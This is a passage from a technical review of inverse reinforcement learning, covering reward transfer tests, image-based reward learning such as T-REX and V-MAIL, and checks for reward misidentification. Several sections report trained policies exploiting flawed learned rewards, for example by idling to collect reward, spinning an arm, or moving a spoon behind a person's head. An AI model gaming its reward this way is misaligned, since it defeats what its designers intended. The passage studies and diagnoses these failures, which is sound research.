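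A harder version put an obstacle between the agent and the goal and supplied 100 demonstrations, all starting from one corner. From new starts, BC-IRL finished at 0.79 ± 0.65 and exact maximum entropy at 0.83 ± 0.01, which is no real difference. The other three methods finished between 1.42 and 2.01. The policy trained alongside BC-IRL's reward had reached 0.08, but a new policy trained from the original starts on the finished reward reached only 0.62 ± 0.60. Later updates to the reward may have overwritten what it learned earlier, as Fu and colleagues had found with adversarial IRL. A hand-written reward for reducing the distance to the goal worked better than the reward BC-IRL learned from the 100 demonstrations over 15 million steps.

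### Reaching for goals outside the training region

Szot and colleagues then used a simulated Fetch robot, whose seven-joint arm had 20 time steps to bring its hand within 10 cm of a goal. In the 100 demonstrations, the goals were inside a cube with 20 cm sides. For the test, the researchers enlarged the cube and trained new policies on the frozen rewards. The second column of the table is the share of test goals that fall inside the original cube, calculated from the cubes' volumes.

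| Side of test cube | Goals inside old cube | BC-IRL reward | Adversarial IRL reward | Adversarial IRL's old policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 51% | 100% | 96% | 89% |
| 40 cm | 13% | 100% | 94% | 57% |
| 55 cm | 5% | 76% | 34% | 38% |

Adversarial IRL's reward generalised well to the medium cube. A hand that never left the original cube could succeed on at most 42% of the goals there, because the others are more than 10 cm away from it. Reusing the reward led to success on 94%, far more than reusing the old policy did. IRL is supposed to have this advantage over copying actions, but on the largest cube, reusing the reward was no better than reusing the policy.

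The gap between the two rewards is wide on the largest cube, with spreads over three seeds of 16 percentage points for BC-IRL and 1 point for adversarial IRL. A second set of tests, which excluded the training region, gave similar results, with 78% for BC-IRL and 34% for adversarial IRL. The comparison does not include a policy trained on the true reward, so it is unclear how much of BC-IRL's remaining 24% was due to the reward and how much to the difficulty of the task.

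Extra demonstrations from the same region barely changed the result on the hardest goals, which lie at a distance that none of the demonstrations covers. With 5, 25, 50 and 100 demonstrations, adversarial IRL succeeded on 42%, 48%, 40% and 38% of these goals, and BC-IRL on 69%, 56%, 70% and 76%. (Szot and colleagues give 34% for adversarial IRL with 100 demonstrations in their main results and 38% in an appendix.) On the medium cube, more demonstrations did help adversarial IRL, whose success rate rose from 84% with five to 93% with 100.

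The last task used a simulated TriFinger, a device with three robotic fingers, and a single demonstration. BC-IRL again finished closer to the goal than adversarial IRL, with an error of 0.006 against 0.012 from the widest range of starting states. Neither method got worse as the range widened, so the difference in accuracy did not come from one method failing farther from the demonstration.

None of these tasks involved images. The point mass has two coordinates, and its reward network had one hidden layer of 128 units, yet most of the methods learned a reward that was of little use between the arms of the X. All the methods used the same demonstrations and the same type of reward network, so BC-IRL differed from the others mainly in its training objective. A reward can therefore fail outside its demonstrations because of the objective and the demonstrations' coverage, even when the inputs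 aren't images. But BC-IRL trained poorly when the policy's learning rate was too high, and its success on Fetch then fell below 30% in several tests, even in the original setting.

### Transfer tests from 2026

Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Does Latent Context Help?*, using records of 3,186 voyages by cargo ships and tankers through the Canadian Arctic, mapped onto 14,206 hexagonal cells. They learned several rewards from the same 20 features, which described the ship, the goal's position, and the weather and ice. They then froze each reward and trained new policies to reach goals from held-out voyages, keeping the map and its dynamics the same.

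The state-only part of adversarial IRL's reward transferred best, with new policies reaching the goal in 81% of trials. A version that used the discriminator's whole output as the reward, without separating out the shaping, reached 59%. This agrees with the 2017 finding that the split helps, although here the goals changed rather than the dynamics. A reward taken from generative adversarial imitation learning did about as well as the unsplit version, at 62%. Its discriminator evidently still gave some information, which it would not have done if training had been perfect.

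The linear reward did worst. Its success rate peaked at 39% during policy training and then fell to 18%, compared with 9% for random moves, as the policies learned to stay in areas of high reward. Reaching the goal ends the voyage, so a positive reward at every step can make never arriving more rewarding than arriving. Demonstrations don't determine the constant added to the reward at each step. This constant is harmless when all trajectories have the same length, but it can matter here because voyages vary in length.

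The ranking reversed when Vaidheeswaran and colleagues planned complete routes directly from the rewards. The linear reward produced the most realistic paths, which deviated from the real route by at most about 46 km, while the nonlinear rewards produced routes 12 to 14 times too long. The linear routes followed the right corridor but, in the examples shown, did not stop at the goal. All the methods used hand-made features, so the study compares forms of reward and does not test learning from raw input. It is still evidence against assuming that a linear reward on sensible features will transfer better than a network.

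In *ConTraIRL*, Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) tested combinations of dynamics and goals that the learner had seen separately but never together. Their method trains one network to represent the dynamics and another the goal. A state's reward is the sum of its similarity to expert states with the same dynamics and its similarity to expert states with the same goal, at the same stage of the task. The environment must supply labels for the dynamics, the goal and the stage.

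When both the dynamics and the goal changed, ConTraIRL earned between 93% and 97% of the expert's return on four simulated bodies. TraIRL, an earlier method with a single shared representation, earned between 50% and 57%. When only the dynamics changed, both methods earned at least 96%. A method that transfers well to new dynamics may therefore transfer poorly when the goal changes too.

These high scores depended on information from the target setting. The learner received 20% of the states in one expert trajectory recorded there, and it kept updating the reward while training in that setting, so the scores do not show how well a frozen reward would transfer. On the half-cheetah, ConTraIRL's score fell from 95% of the expert's return to 53% with half as many target states, and to 27% with a quarter as many. With none, all four methods compared scored between 3% and 6%. Gui and colleagues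 do not claim that their method works without such states.

Villin and colleagues rely on better source demonstrations instead of examples from the target. Their learner first cycles through the available dynamics to estimate the reward reliably, then chooses among them to reduce its remaining uncertainty. Their guarantee covers transfer to any dynamics, and its rate does not depend on how many dynamics the learner can choose from.

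The shipping study and ConTraIRL's main comparison don't include BC-IRL, so they don't show whether its advantage on short reaching tasks would carry over to voyages of hundreds of steps or to changed dynamics. One reason for doubt is that BC-IRL's model-based variant, which planned with an exact model of the dynamics, failed on the 50-step obstacle task. Szot and colleagues suspect that differentiating through a longer plan was too difficult.

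## Experiments that learn rewards from images

An image gives a reward network far more inputs than the coordinates used in the experiments so far. The usual tests are games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. After standard preprocessing, the input is four successive frames of 84 × 84 grey pixels, or 28,224 numbers. The simulated humanoid, one of the harder control tasks, has 376. With so many inputs, a huge number of rewards that depend on accidental details of the picture fit a few demonstrations.

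Most image experiments report only how well the policy performs at the end of training, which measures imitation but doesn't show whether the learned reward can be reused.

### Adversarial IRL on two video games

In *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) adapted adversarial IRL to images by using convolutional networks for both the policy and the discriminator. They used eight demonstration trajectories from an artificial expert trained on the true score. They tested the method on Catcher, a simple game in which a paddle catches falling blocks, and on Enduro, an Atari racing game.

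Games have other difficulties besides the number of pixels. Their rewards can change abruptly, since a shot that misses by one pixel earns nothing. Experts may also dodge an obstacle on either side. A network that fails to distinguish these cases may reward both left and right in the same position, and the resulting policy may move too little in either direction and crash.

The plain convolutional version scored zero on Enduro, the same as random play. After several improvements, the method scored some points, but the expert scored over 400. The improved policies learned to accelerate and stay on the road, but not to avoid other cars. On Catcher, the best versions came close to the expert, although the results varied widely.

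### How a discriminator overfits a few recordings

Adversarial training fails if the discriminator memorises the demonstrations. A discriminator that has memorised every frame of the eight Catcher recordings might give each frame from the current policy a 1% chance of coming from the expert, whether the paddle is under the block or on the far side of the screen. The reward log D − log(1 − D) is about −4.6 in both cases, so the policy gets no signal about which frame is better. A discriminator that had learned the task might give the frames with the paddle under the block a 20% chance, for a reward of about −1.4.

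To test for this, Tucker and colleagues showed the discriminator new trajectories from the same expert. If it attributes more than half of the steps in them to the policy, it has learned the particular recordings rather than how the expert plays.

They made three changes to the plain version:

- **More background data.** The plain version compared the demonstrations with the policy's latest 1,024 steps. The improved version also kept steps from earlier rounds, which makes the policy's side of the comparison larger and more varied. This takes environment samples but no further demonstrations.
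- **Reward normalisation.** The policy learns partly by comparing its rewards with a prediction based on past rewards. If an update to the discriminator lowers every reward by 5, all actions suddenly look worse than expected. Tucker and colleagues therefore rescaled the rewards after each update to keep their mean and spread fixed.
- **A pixel-class autoencoder.** An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. Tucker and colleagues trained one on frames from random play and fed the short list to the discriminator, while the policy still saw the full image.

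Ordinary autoencoders often left the ball or paddle out of their reconstructions. A ball of 2 × 2 pixels covers less than 0.06% of the frame, so omitting it hardly affects the average error. The pixel-class version uses the small number of colours in these games. For each pixel, it predicts the probability of each of several classes, each with its own typical grey value and spread. If a class's spread is narrow, mistaking a ball pixel for background makes the observed image very improbable, so training penalises the mistake heavily. In reconstructed frames from the game Pong, the ball was much sharper than with an ordinary autoencoder.

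### What the autoencoder contributed

The experiments give little support to the abstract's claim that the autoencoder makes better use of the expert demonstrations, or to the discussion's claim that it substantially improves performance. On Catcher, the autoencoder brought no benefit, and the largest gain came from more background data. On Enduro, the version with more background data scored some points with or without the autoencoder. Every run used eight demonstrations, so the experiments could not show whether the autoencoder reduces the number needed.

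The autoencoder reduced overfitting. On Enduro, the discriminator misjudged fewer unseen expert steps with the compressed input and 1,024 frames of data than with raw images and about 16,000 frames. But the amount of background data had more effect on how well the policy played. This may be because Tucker and colleagues collected the extra data by training the policy for more rounds between discriminator updates, which also gave the policy longer to adapt to each version of the reward. Their comparison does not separate this effect from that of the larger dataset.

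In his master's thesis, *On the Scalability of Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning in High-Dimensional State Spaces*, Maathuis (2020) tried three kinds of autoencoder with adversarial IRL on Catcher, Pong and Freeway. He concluded that the autoencoders could help when the images are relatively complex but could also hinder reward learning. He judged the rewards only by the policies trained with them.

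### Ranking poor demonstrations

T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation) avoids adversarial training between a policy and a discriminator by learning the reward from ranked demonstrations. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) used 12 demonstrations of each game, taken from an agent at different stages of training and ranked by their true scores. They masked the scores on the screen and did not give the reward network the agent's actions.

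The network learns to predict which of two recordings ranks higher, using the same formula as FERL but with a recording's total reward in place of a state's feature value. Twelve ranked demonstrations give 66 pairs. To get more training examples, the researchers cut these into 6,000 pairs of clips for most games, with 50 to 100 observations in each clip. They assumed that the clip from the better demonstration was better, which is sometimes wrong because a good player can play badly for a moment.

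Rankings rule out rewards that demonstrations alone cannot, including a reward of zero everywhere. The low-ranked recordings also give the network examples of failure. Learning the reward takes no environment samples, because the network only compares existing recordings. The reward is then fixed, and a new policy trains on it for 50 million frames. T-REX therefore tests whether a fixed image-based reward can train a policy from scratch, though only in the original game.

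The table gives true scores. The results for T-REX and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) are averages over 30 games for the best of three training runs, so they are somewhat optimistic.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 355.5 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 0.28 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 0.28 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | −21 |
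| Q*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 370.2 |

T-REX and GAIL both learned from images. T-REX beat the best of its 12 demonstrations in seven of the eight games. GAIL had ten different demonstrations, all from the stage of training that had produced T-REX's best one, and it also saw the actions. But it lacked the rankings, so the comparison doesn't show how much of GAIL's failure was due to images.

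The researchers also built some knowledge of games into the training. The clip from the better demonstration never started earlier in the game than the other clip, which favours rewards that rise as the game progresses. Finn and colleagues had used a similar preference in robot tasks that involve reaching a target. For Enduro, short clips didn't work, so the network had to compare whole games with some frames skipped.

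### Where the learned ranking stops working

Brown and colleagues tested the learned reward by comparing its predictions with the true scores of playthroughs that were much better than any demonstration. The predictions agreed well with the true scores in five games but less well in Pong, Q*bert and Hero. In Q*bert, the policy had found a repeatable way to score points that no demonstration showed, by luring an enemy off the edge of the board. The policy's score of 32,345.8 is therefore poor evidence that the network had learned the game's true reward.

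In Pong, the learned reward favoured long, close games. Two details of the method may have contributed. The clips in each pair had equal length, so the rankings did not determine the reward's additive constant. The researchers also mapped the rewards to between 0 and 1 before training the policy, so every extra step of play added to the total.

T-REX did less well with human data in some games. Learning from 12 ranked recordings of novices, it beat the best novice on Q*bert (6,869 against 875) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210), but scored lower on Ms Pacman (551 against 1,360) and Montezuma's Revenge (0 against 2,600). Brown and colleagues point out that the last two games, like Hero, involve finding a way through a maze while pursuing several objectives.

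In another test, online workers ranked the artificial demonstrations by watching pairs of videos. The majority judgement matched the true order for 59% to 88% of the usable pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. On Enduro, where the workers were least accurate, its score fell from 586.8 to 0.03.

### A weighted sum of 64 learned features

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, returned to a weighted sum of features, but had a network learn the features from images. Their method, Bayesian REX, first trains a network to summarise each stack of frames in 64 numbers. The summary has to help with five tasks:

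- reconstructing the image;
- predicting which action led from one state to the next;
- predicting the next state from the current one and the action;
- estimating how much time separates two states;
- predicting which demonstration ranks higher.

All the training data come from the same 12 demonstrations that T-REX used. The method then freezes the summary and searches for weights w that explain the rankings. A recording's total reward is w·Φ, where Φ is the sum of its 64 features over time. Since Φ doesn't depend on the weights, the computer calculates it once per recording and can then test new weights with very little computation. It makes small random changes to the weights and tends to keep new weights that explain the rankings well. A laptop can generate 100,000 sets of weights in about five minutes, and the spread among them shows how uncertain the reward is.

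Policies trained on the average of these rewards beat the best demonstration in all five games tested. They scored higher than T-REX on Beam Rider (5,505 against 3,336), Breakout (391 against 221) and Space Invaders (1,119 against 1,033), but lower on Enduro (488 against 587) and slightly lower on Seaquest (735 against 747). A weighted sum can therefore work about as well as a fully trainable network on images if the features are good. Here both the features and the weights came from the demonstrations, so no one had to list the features by hand.

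The rankings matter as much as the features. Brown and colleagues compared their method with standard Bayesian IRL, which learns from unranked demonstrations, on small grids with four known features. With ten or more demonstrations, their method learned the reward from ranked random behaviour about as well as standard Bayesian IRL did from the same number of optimal demonstrations. With only two, the loss relative to an optimal policy was 1.779 for their method and 0.044 for standard Bayesian IRL, because two ranked demonstrations provide a single comparison.

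### A high predicted reward for doing nothing

In Beam Rider, better players survive longer, so a reward function that gives a little reward at every step explains the rankings fairly well. To see whether a policy could exploit this, Brown and colleagues tested one that never acts. It scored nothing but survived for 99,994 steps, until the game timed out. Its total under the average learned reward was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for a policy that had scored 2,587 points in 2,965 steps. The idle policy received about one-nineteenth as much reward per step, but its total was higher because it lasted about 34 times as long.

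When game length was fixed at 1,000 steps, the same kind of reward ranked four human players correctly. It even gave a low total to a player who moved and fired convincingly while trying not to hit anything. The network had learned something about the game, but comparing games of different lengths could hide this.

The spread among the rewards revealed the problem in Beam Rider, where the fifth percentile of the idle policy's predicted total was −1,557. The spread was less helpful in Breakout. The table shows the average prediction for four policies, with the fifth percentile in brackets.

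| Breakout policy | True score | First prediction | After two more rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak player | 1.9 | 1.5 (0.5) | 0.7 (0.3) |
| Better player | 41.2 | 13.9 (6.2) | 26.3 (17.1) |
| Trained on the most probable learned reward | 401.0 | 98.2 (−370.2) | 606.8 (289.1) |
| Never releases the ball | 0 | 41.2 (1.0) | −5.0 (−13.5) |

At first, a cautious user who went by the fifth percentile would have rejected the best policy and preferred the idle policy, which never releases the ball, over the weak player. The demonstrations had scored at most 32 points, so they could not show whether hitting the upper bricks was good or bad. Two new recordings corrected both predictions because they showed behaviour that the original 12 did not. One was of the best policy, ranked above the demonstrations, and the other was of the idle policy, ranked below them.

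### Learning a model of the environment as well

Rafailov, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models*, kept the adversarial training but ran most of it inside a learned simulator. Their method, V-MAIL, compresses the images and actions so far into a short latent state and learns to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. The network learns the compression by reconstructing the images and keeping its latent states close to the predicted ones.

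V-MAIL repeatedly collects new trajectories from the real environment, improves this world model, and trains the policy inside it. The discriminator compares the expert's latent states and actions with those that the current policy produces in the world model. The world model supplies plenty of fresh samples from the policy without running it in the environment each time, whereas Tucker and colleagues had to reuse data from older policies to get a larger sample.

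An inaccurate world model can still mislead the policy. Suppose that, for every state and action, the model's predicted probabilities differ from the true ones by at most α in total variation, which is the largest possible error in the probability of any event. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall from the expert is at most

R_max/(1 − γ) × (mismatch between the policy in the model and the expert) + αR_max/(1 − γ)²

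Here R_max is the largest reward for a single step. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.001, the second term is 10 R_max, a tenth of the largest possible total reward. A policy that matches the expert exactly inside the model could still lose that much in the real environment.

With ten demonstrations, V-MAIL performed nearly as well as the expert on four of five image-based tasks: two simulated walking or running bodies, a car-racing game and a three-fingered robotic hand. It needed about 200,000 environment steps for the racing game and fewer than 100,000 for the hand. On the fifth task, in which a hand with 26 controls rotates two balls, it had limited success and the other methods had none. The two adversarial or reward-based baselines without a world model often improved quickly and then became unstable.

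Rafailov and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations on the walking and running tasks. Performance fell only slightly with five. With one, V-MAIL still did well on the running task but fell short of the expert on the walking task. It beat the baselines' final results in every case, even though they had ten demonstrations. This is good evidence that imitation from pixels doesn't always require many demonstrations, but V-MAIL also needs environment samples to train its world model.

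Another test used the world model only to compress the images and trained the policy on real trajectories. Training was more stable than from raw pixels but about 30% less efficient in environment samples than full V-MAIL. Compression therefore helped more clearly here than on Catcher, perhaps because the compressed images also had to support predictions of what came next.

### Transferring the model and replacing the reward

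In V-MAIL's transfer experiments, Rafailov and colleagues reused a world model, not a learned reward. They trained the model on a simulated body that stood or ran, then used it to learn walking without any new environment samples. The policy reached 92.7% of the expert's return. In a similar test, where a robotic hand had to turn an object in a new direction, the policy reached 97.9%. Reusing the policy from the most similar earlier task reached only 21.3% for walking and 5.6% for turning the object.

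However, V-MAIL kept its world model but replaced the old reward by training a new discriminator on ten demonstrations of each new task. Reusing the world model saves environment samples, but it doesn't show that a reward learned from images can guide a new policy elsewhere.

### Image-based results from 2025 and 2026

Tucker and colleagues had suggested that limiting the information available to the discriminator might reduce overfitting on Atari. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) includes VAIL, a method that does this, as a baseline. Over six Atari games, VAIL averaged 0.37 times the expert's score and beat the expert only in Krull. ILDE, the paper's new method, averaged 5.33 times the expert's score.

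Most of ILDE's advantage evidently didn't come from learning a better reward from the demonstrations. ILDE combines an imitation reward like VAIL's with incentives to explore. Without the imitation reward, it still scored 4.71 times as much as the expert on average, and its score in Krull went up. Exploration can be valuable in games where staying alive and seeing new things tends to raise the score.

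The learned reward has a larger role in SAILOR, which *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (2025) tests on a dozen image-based manipulation tasks. SAILOR learns a world model and a reward model, and uses them to search for better actions than its initial policy would take. It outperformed diffusion policies, which learn to copy the expert's actions by turning random noise into plausible movements, even when they were given five to ten times as many demonstrations. SAILOR also collects experience in the environment to improve its world model, so it needs fewer demonstrations partly because it uses environment samples. Its developers report that the reward model detects subtle failures at different stages of a task, which is better evidence about the reward than a success rate alone. But the comparison with diffusion policies tests the whole system, so it does not show how much the reward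 contributes.

MPAIL2, the method in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026), needs no record of the expert's actions. It encodes successive observations, learns to predict how actions change the encoding, and plans with the learned reward. The reward depends on the current and next encoded states, so it can represent shaping without tying it to the effects of particular actions. That could help a frozen reward remain useful when the dynamics change, if the encoder still works in the new setting. However, MPAIL2 updates the encoder, dynamics model and reward together throughout training, so good behaviour at the end would not by itself show that the reward could be reused.

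## Inspecting learned rewards for wrong features

A policy that behaves well shows only that its reward ranks the right behaviour above the alternatives available at the time. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) that if the best outcome later becomes unreachable, the same reward may lead the agent to the worst one.

Low error on held-out recordings is weak evidence that a learned reward uses the right features, because a wrong feature that accompanies the right one in the training data usually does so in the held-out data too. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, describe a car whose dashboard shows a light whenever the driver brakes. A reward for braking while the light is on fits every recording, although the light is not why the driver brakes. This is an example of reward misidentification,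 in which a learned reward fits its training data but depends on the wrong properties of the state.

A policy can behave badly even when the learned reward is good, because reinforcement learning may fail to find a good policy for that reward. Researchers have therefore developed ways to examine the reward directly.

### Attributions and altered inputs

Michaud and colleagues used two attribution methods to estimate how much each part of the input affects the reward. Gradient saliency computes the derivative of the reward with respect to each input. Occlusion blurs one region of an image at a time and records how much the reward changes. The researchers used the results to identify features the network might be using, then tested these hypotheses with images they had altered by hand.

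Michaud and colleagues fitted their rewards to the true reward's numerical values on an expert's trajectories, which provide far more information than demonstrations do. The networks still learned surprising rules. In one task, an agent on an 11 × 11 grid earned 1 for covering a goal block, which appeared in one of two corners. The true reward depends on where the goal is in the image before the move and whether the agent covers it afterwards. The learned reward depended almost entirely on the image after the move. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it was 1 whenever no goal was visible, which fits the recordings because the agent hides the block by covering it. Tests on altered images supported this. When the goal was deleted, the learned reward was close to 1 instead of 0, and when a second goal was added, it was about 0 for reaching either one.

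In a new environment with goals in both corners, the learned reward's values were wrong. But a policy trained on it did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still earned slightly more learned reward than anything else. The learned reward would fail badly in an environment with an object that deleted the goals, because the agent would head for that object.

In the Atari game Seaquest, the learned reward depended most on the score display, which T-REX's developers had masked. The display mattered less in Breakout, where it changes one step after the player earns the points. Removing the display from Seaquest made the learned reward much noisier, and the score of a policy trained on that reward fell from 712 to 540. But the score of a policy trained on the true reward also fell, from 1,746 to 934, so the drop does not show that the learned reward had become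 less useful.

Attributions can thus flag changes that barely affect behaviour and miss others that do affect it. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) tested attributions for game-playing policies. In its experiments on the game Amidar, alterations to the displayed score harmed performance to different degrees but produced similar saliency maps.

### A distance that ignores shaping and scale

Comparing a learned reward with the true one value by value would count harmless differences, such as potential shaping, as errors. Gleave and colleagues' EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) distance removes such differences from the comparison.

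1. Replace each reward R with a standard form:

   C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently at random. Shaping cancels because a potential that lowers R(s, a, s′) by Φ(s) raises −R(s, A, S′) by the same amount. The distance between two rewards depends on the correlation ρ between their standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. Multiplying either form by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change ρ. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

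The three-state example shows why the coverage distribution matters. Suppose every action at A or B leads back to S, and step 1 draws states and actions uniformly. The true reward's standard form is 0.9 for arriving at A, −0.9 for arriving at B and 0 for arriving at S. The shaped copy's standard form is 0.9 for choosing left at S, −0.9 for choosing right and 0 otherwise. In the original environment, the two forms agree on every transition, so their distance is 0. Once left leads to B, their correlation is 0 and their distance is about 0.71. EPIC therefore detects the fault only if the evaluator includes the new transition in the coverage distribution.

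Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the loss from using the wrong reward, even under new dynamics, if the coverage distribution includes the transitions the optimal policies would make. Calculating the distance also requires a true reward, or a trusted substitute, to compare with the learned one. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that step 1 evaluates the learned reward on random combinations of states outside its training data, where the network's values are inaccurate.

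Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in the maze that Fu and colleagues had used, with a coverage distribution that mixed expert and random behaviour. The table gives average true returns over nine training runs, and higher is better.

| Source of the reward | EPIC distance | Policy trained alongside | New policy, same maze | New policy, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
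| Fitted to true reward values | 0.03 | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.06 | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | 0.40 | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | 0.89 | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Here adversarial IRL imitated the expert well but learned rewards that could not train a new policy, even in the same maze. The state-only result conflicts with Fu and colleagues' 2017 finding that a state-only reward still worked after the wall moved. Differences in the reward network or training may explain this, but the 2017 result is evidently not easy to reproduce.

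### Retraining on the frozen reward

The maze results show why retraining is a useful check even when the environment stays the same. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied retraining with rewards learned from preferences (judgements about which of two trajectories is better). They trained a reward and a policy together on HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, then froze the reward and trained new policies from scratch.

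Every run used 2,000 comparisons, but the first policy trained for different lengths of time, from 1 million to 8 million steps in the two examples McKinney and colleagues examined. Longer training improved the first policy but made the new policies worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the longest runs produced too many comparisons between good trajectories and too few that could guide a policy from bad behaviour to good. This would leave a new policy without guidance early in training, when it still performs badly. Fu and colleagues had found the same problem with adversarial IRL.

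In a 20 × 20 grid, individual reward networks sometimes gave spuriously high rewards to places that the first policy had rarely visited, and new policies went there. Averaging five networks reduced these peaks, and every new policy then did at least as well as the one trained alongside the reward. The effect of longer training did not appear in another small grid, so the HalfCheetah result may not be general.

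How long the new policy trains also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects a flawed reward using preferences. New policies trained on the repaired rewards were nearly optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in glucose monitoring, performance got worse when the new policy trained for many more steps than the repair had used.

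### Accurate rewards that produce bad policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed study of reward misidentification and combines all these checks. Its three main tasks are simulated. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth. In Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm.

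They generated trajectories by replacing between none and all of an expert's actions with random ones, and used the true reward to decide which trajectory in each pair was better. The largest dataset compared all 52,326 pairs of 324 trajectories. A network with two hidden layers learned the reward from states and actions, and they then trained a new policy on this reward for a million steps. In the table, the figure before each slash is for this policy and the figure after it is for a policy trained on the true reward. The results are averages over three runs.

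| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Total learned reward | Total true reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

The learned reward gave the worse policy the higher total in every task. Reinforcement learning had therefore optimised the learned reward successfully, and the error was in the reward itself.

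In Reacher, the policy folded the arm and spun it very fast. Angular velocity was slightly correlated with true reward in the training data, and the network had given it a small positive weight. Suppose that weight is 0.1 and that arms in the recordings turn at up to 5 units. Velocity then adds at most 0.5 to the learned reward for a step, too little to make many comparisons wrong. A policy that spins the arm at 100 units gets 10 from velocity, which can outweigh everything else. The correlation fails at such speeds, but the recordings contain no examples of them. A small error in the learned reward can therefore have a large effect, because optimisation pushes the policy towards states where the error is largest.

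In Feeding, the network learned the wrong feature from a relevant input. The spoon approached the mouth from the front in most recordings, so the signed difference between their positions predicted success about as well as the distance did. The network rewarded reducing the signed difference, and the policy moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

More comparisons helped in some tasks but not in others. As their number rose from 780 to 7,140 and then 52,326, success in Feeding rose from 6% to 44% and then 60%. In Itch Scratching, success never exceeded about 1%. In Reacher, it rose from 4% to 10%, but the true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7. In HalfCheetah, the learned reward no longer favoured the worse policy with the two larger datasets. Tien and colleagues attribute this to HalfCheetah's simple true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed.

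### Distractors, mistakes and missing information

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time.

**Distractor features** are inputs that do not affect the true reward, such as the angles and angular velocities in Reacher. Removing them greatly improved the policy, and performance declined almost in proportion to the number left in. In Feeding, removing distractors did not help, because the main error involved the position of the spoon relative to the mouth.

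Noise in the simulated person's preferences made policies much worse while test accuracy stayed high. The simulated person sometimes chose at random in close cases, gave less weight to early events, skipped pairs of poor trajectories, or reversed 10% of the answers. Some rewards with 99.5% accuracy on validation data produced worse policies than others with 98.5%. In Feeding, random choices in close cases brought the learned reward slightly closer to the true one on the training data (EPIC distance 0.136, against 0.165 without noise) but farther from it on the states the policies visited (0.164 against 0.130).

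When the reward network in the Feeding task could not observe the food, the policy brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled its contents, and success fell from 97% to 4%. A policy with the same limited view succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward, so the missing information mattered for learning the reward but not for doing the task. The 97% success rate with full information is well above the 60% in the main comparison, which suggests that results on Feeding depend heavily on the set-up.

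A larger network did not reliably bring the learned reward closer to the true reward either. In one comparison, it was closer than a smaller network on the training data (0.210 against 0.233) but farther on the states visited during optimisation (0.707 against 0.598).

### Low-level inputs against a hand-made feature

The Itch Scratching task allows a direct comparison of low-level and hand-made inputs. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact, and presses with limited force. The network received the positions and forces needed to detect a scratch, but learning still failed with more data, a larger network, perfect preferences and no distractors. When Tien and colleagues added an input that indicated whether the robot had just scratched the spot, performance improved dramatically.

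This is good evidence that a network can miss a relevant combination of inputs even when it is trained on plenty of comparisons. But the added feature came from the simulator's definition of the task and was exactly right, like the ideal features in the grid benchmarks. Some other feature lists would not have helped. In Feeding, a weighted sum of signed coordinates would be as likely as the network to send the spoon behind the head, while a list that included the distance to the mouth would avoid that error.

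### What carries over from preferences to demonstrations

Tien and colleagues' results concern preferences, but demonstrations can contain the same misleading correlations. *CIVIL* (2025), which studies imitation from images, considers a person who always demonstrates picking up a cup next to a bowl. Infinitely many ways of weighting the positions of the cup and the bowl fit those demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues found a similar problem when they gave their feature networks correlated positions and orientations.

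Demonstrations are probably more vulnerable than preferences at this stage because they contain no labelled failures to contrast with the successes. Tien and colleagues' network had at least been trained on examples of arms missing the target, and had learned to rank them lower.

Many IRL methods have a safeguard during optimisation, though. Guided cost learning and adversarial IRL keep sampling the current policy, so if the arm began to spin, the next update would lower the reward for spinning. This corrects the reward only for behaviour the policy tries during training, and it stops once the reward is frozen. In the maze experiments of Gleave and colleagues, the adversarial reward guided the policy trained alongside it but not a new one, which fits this account.

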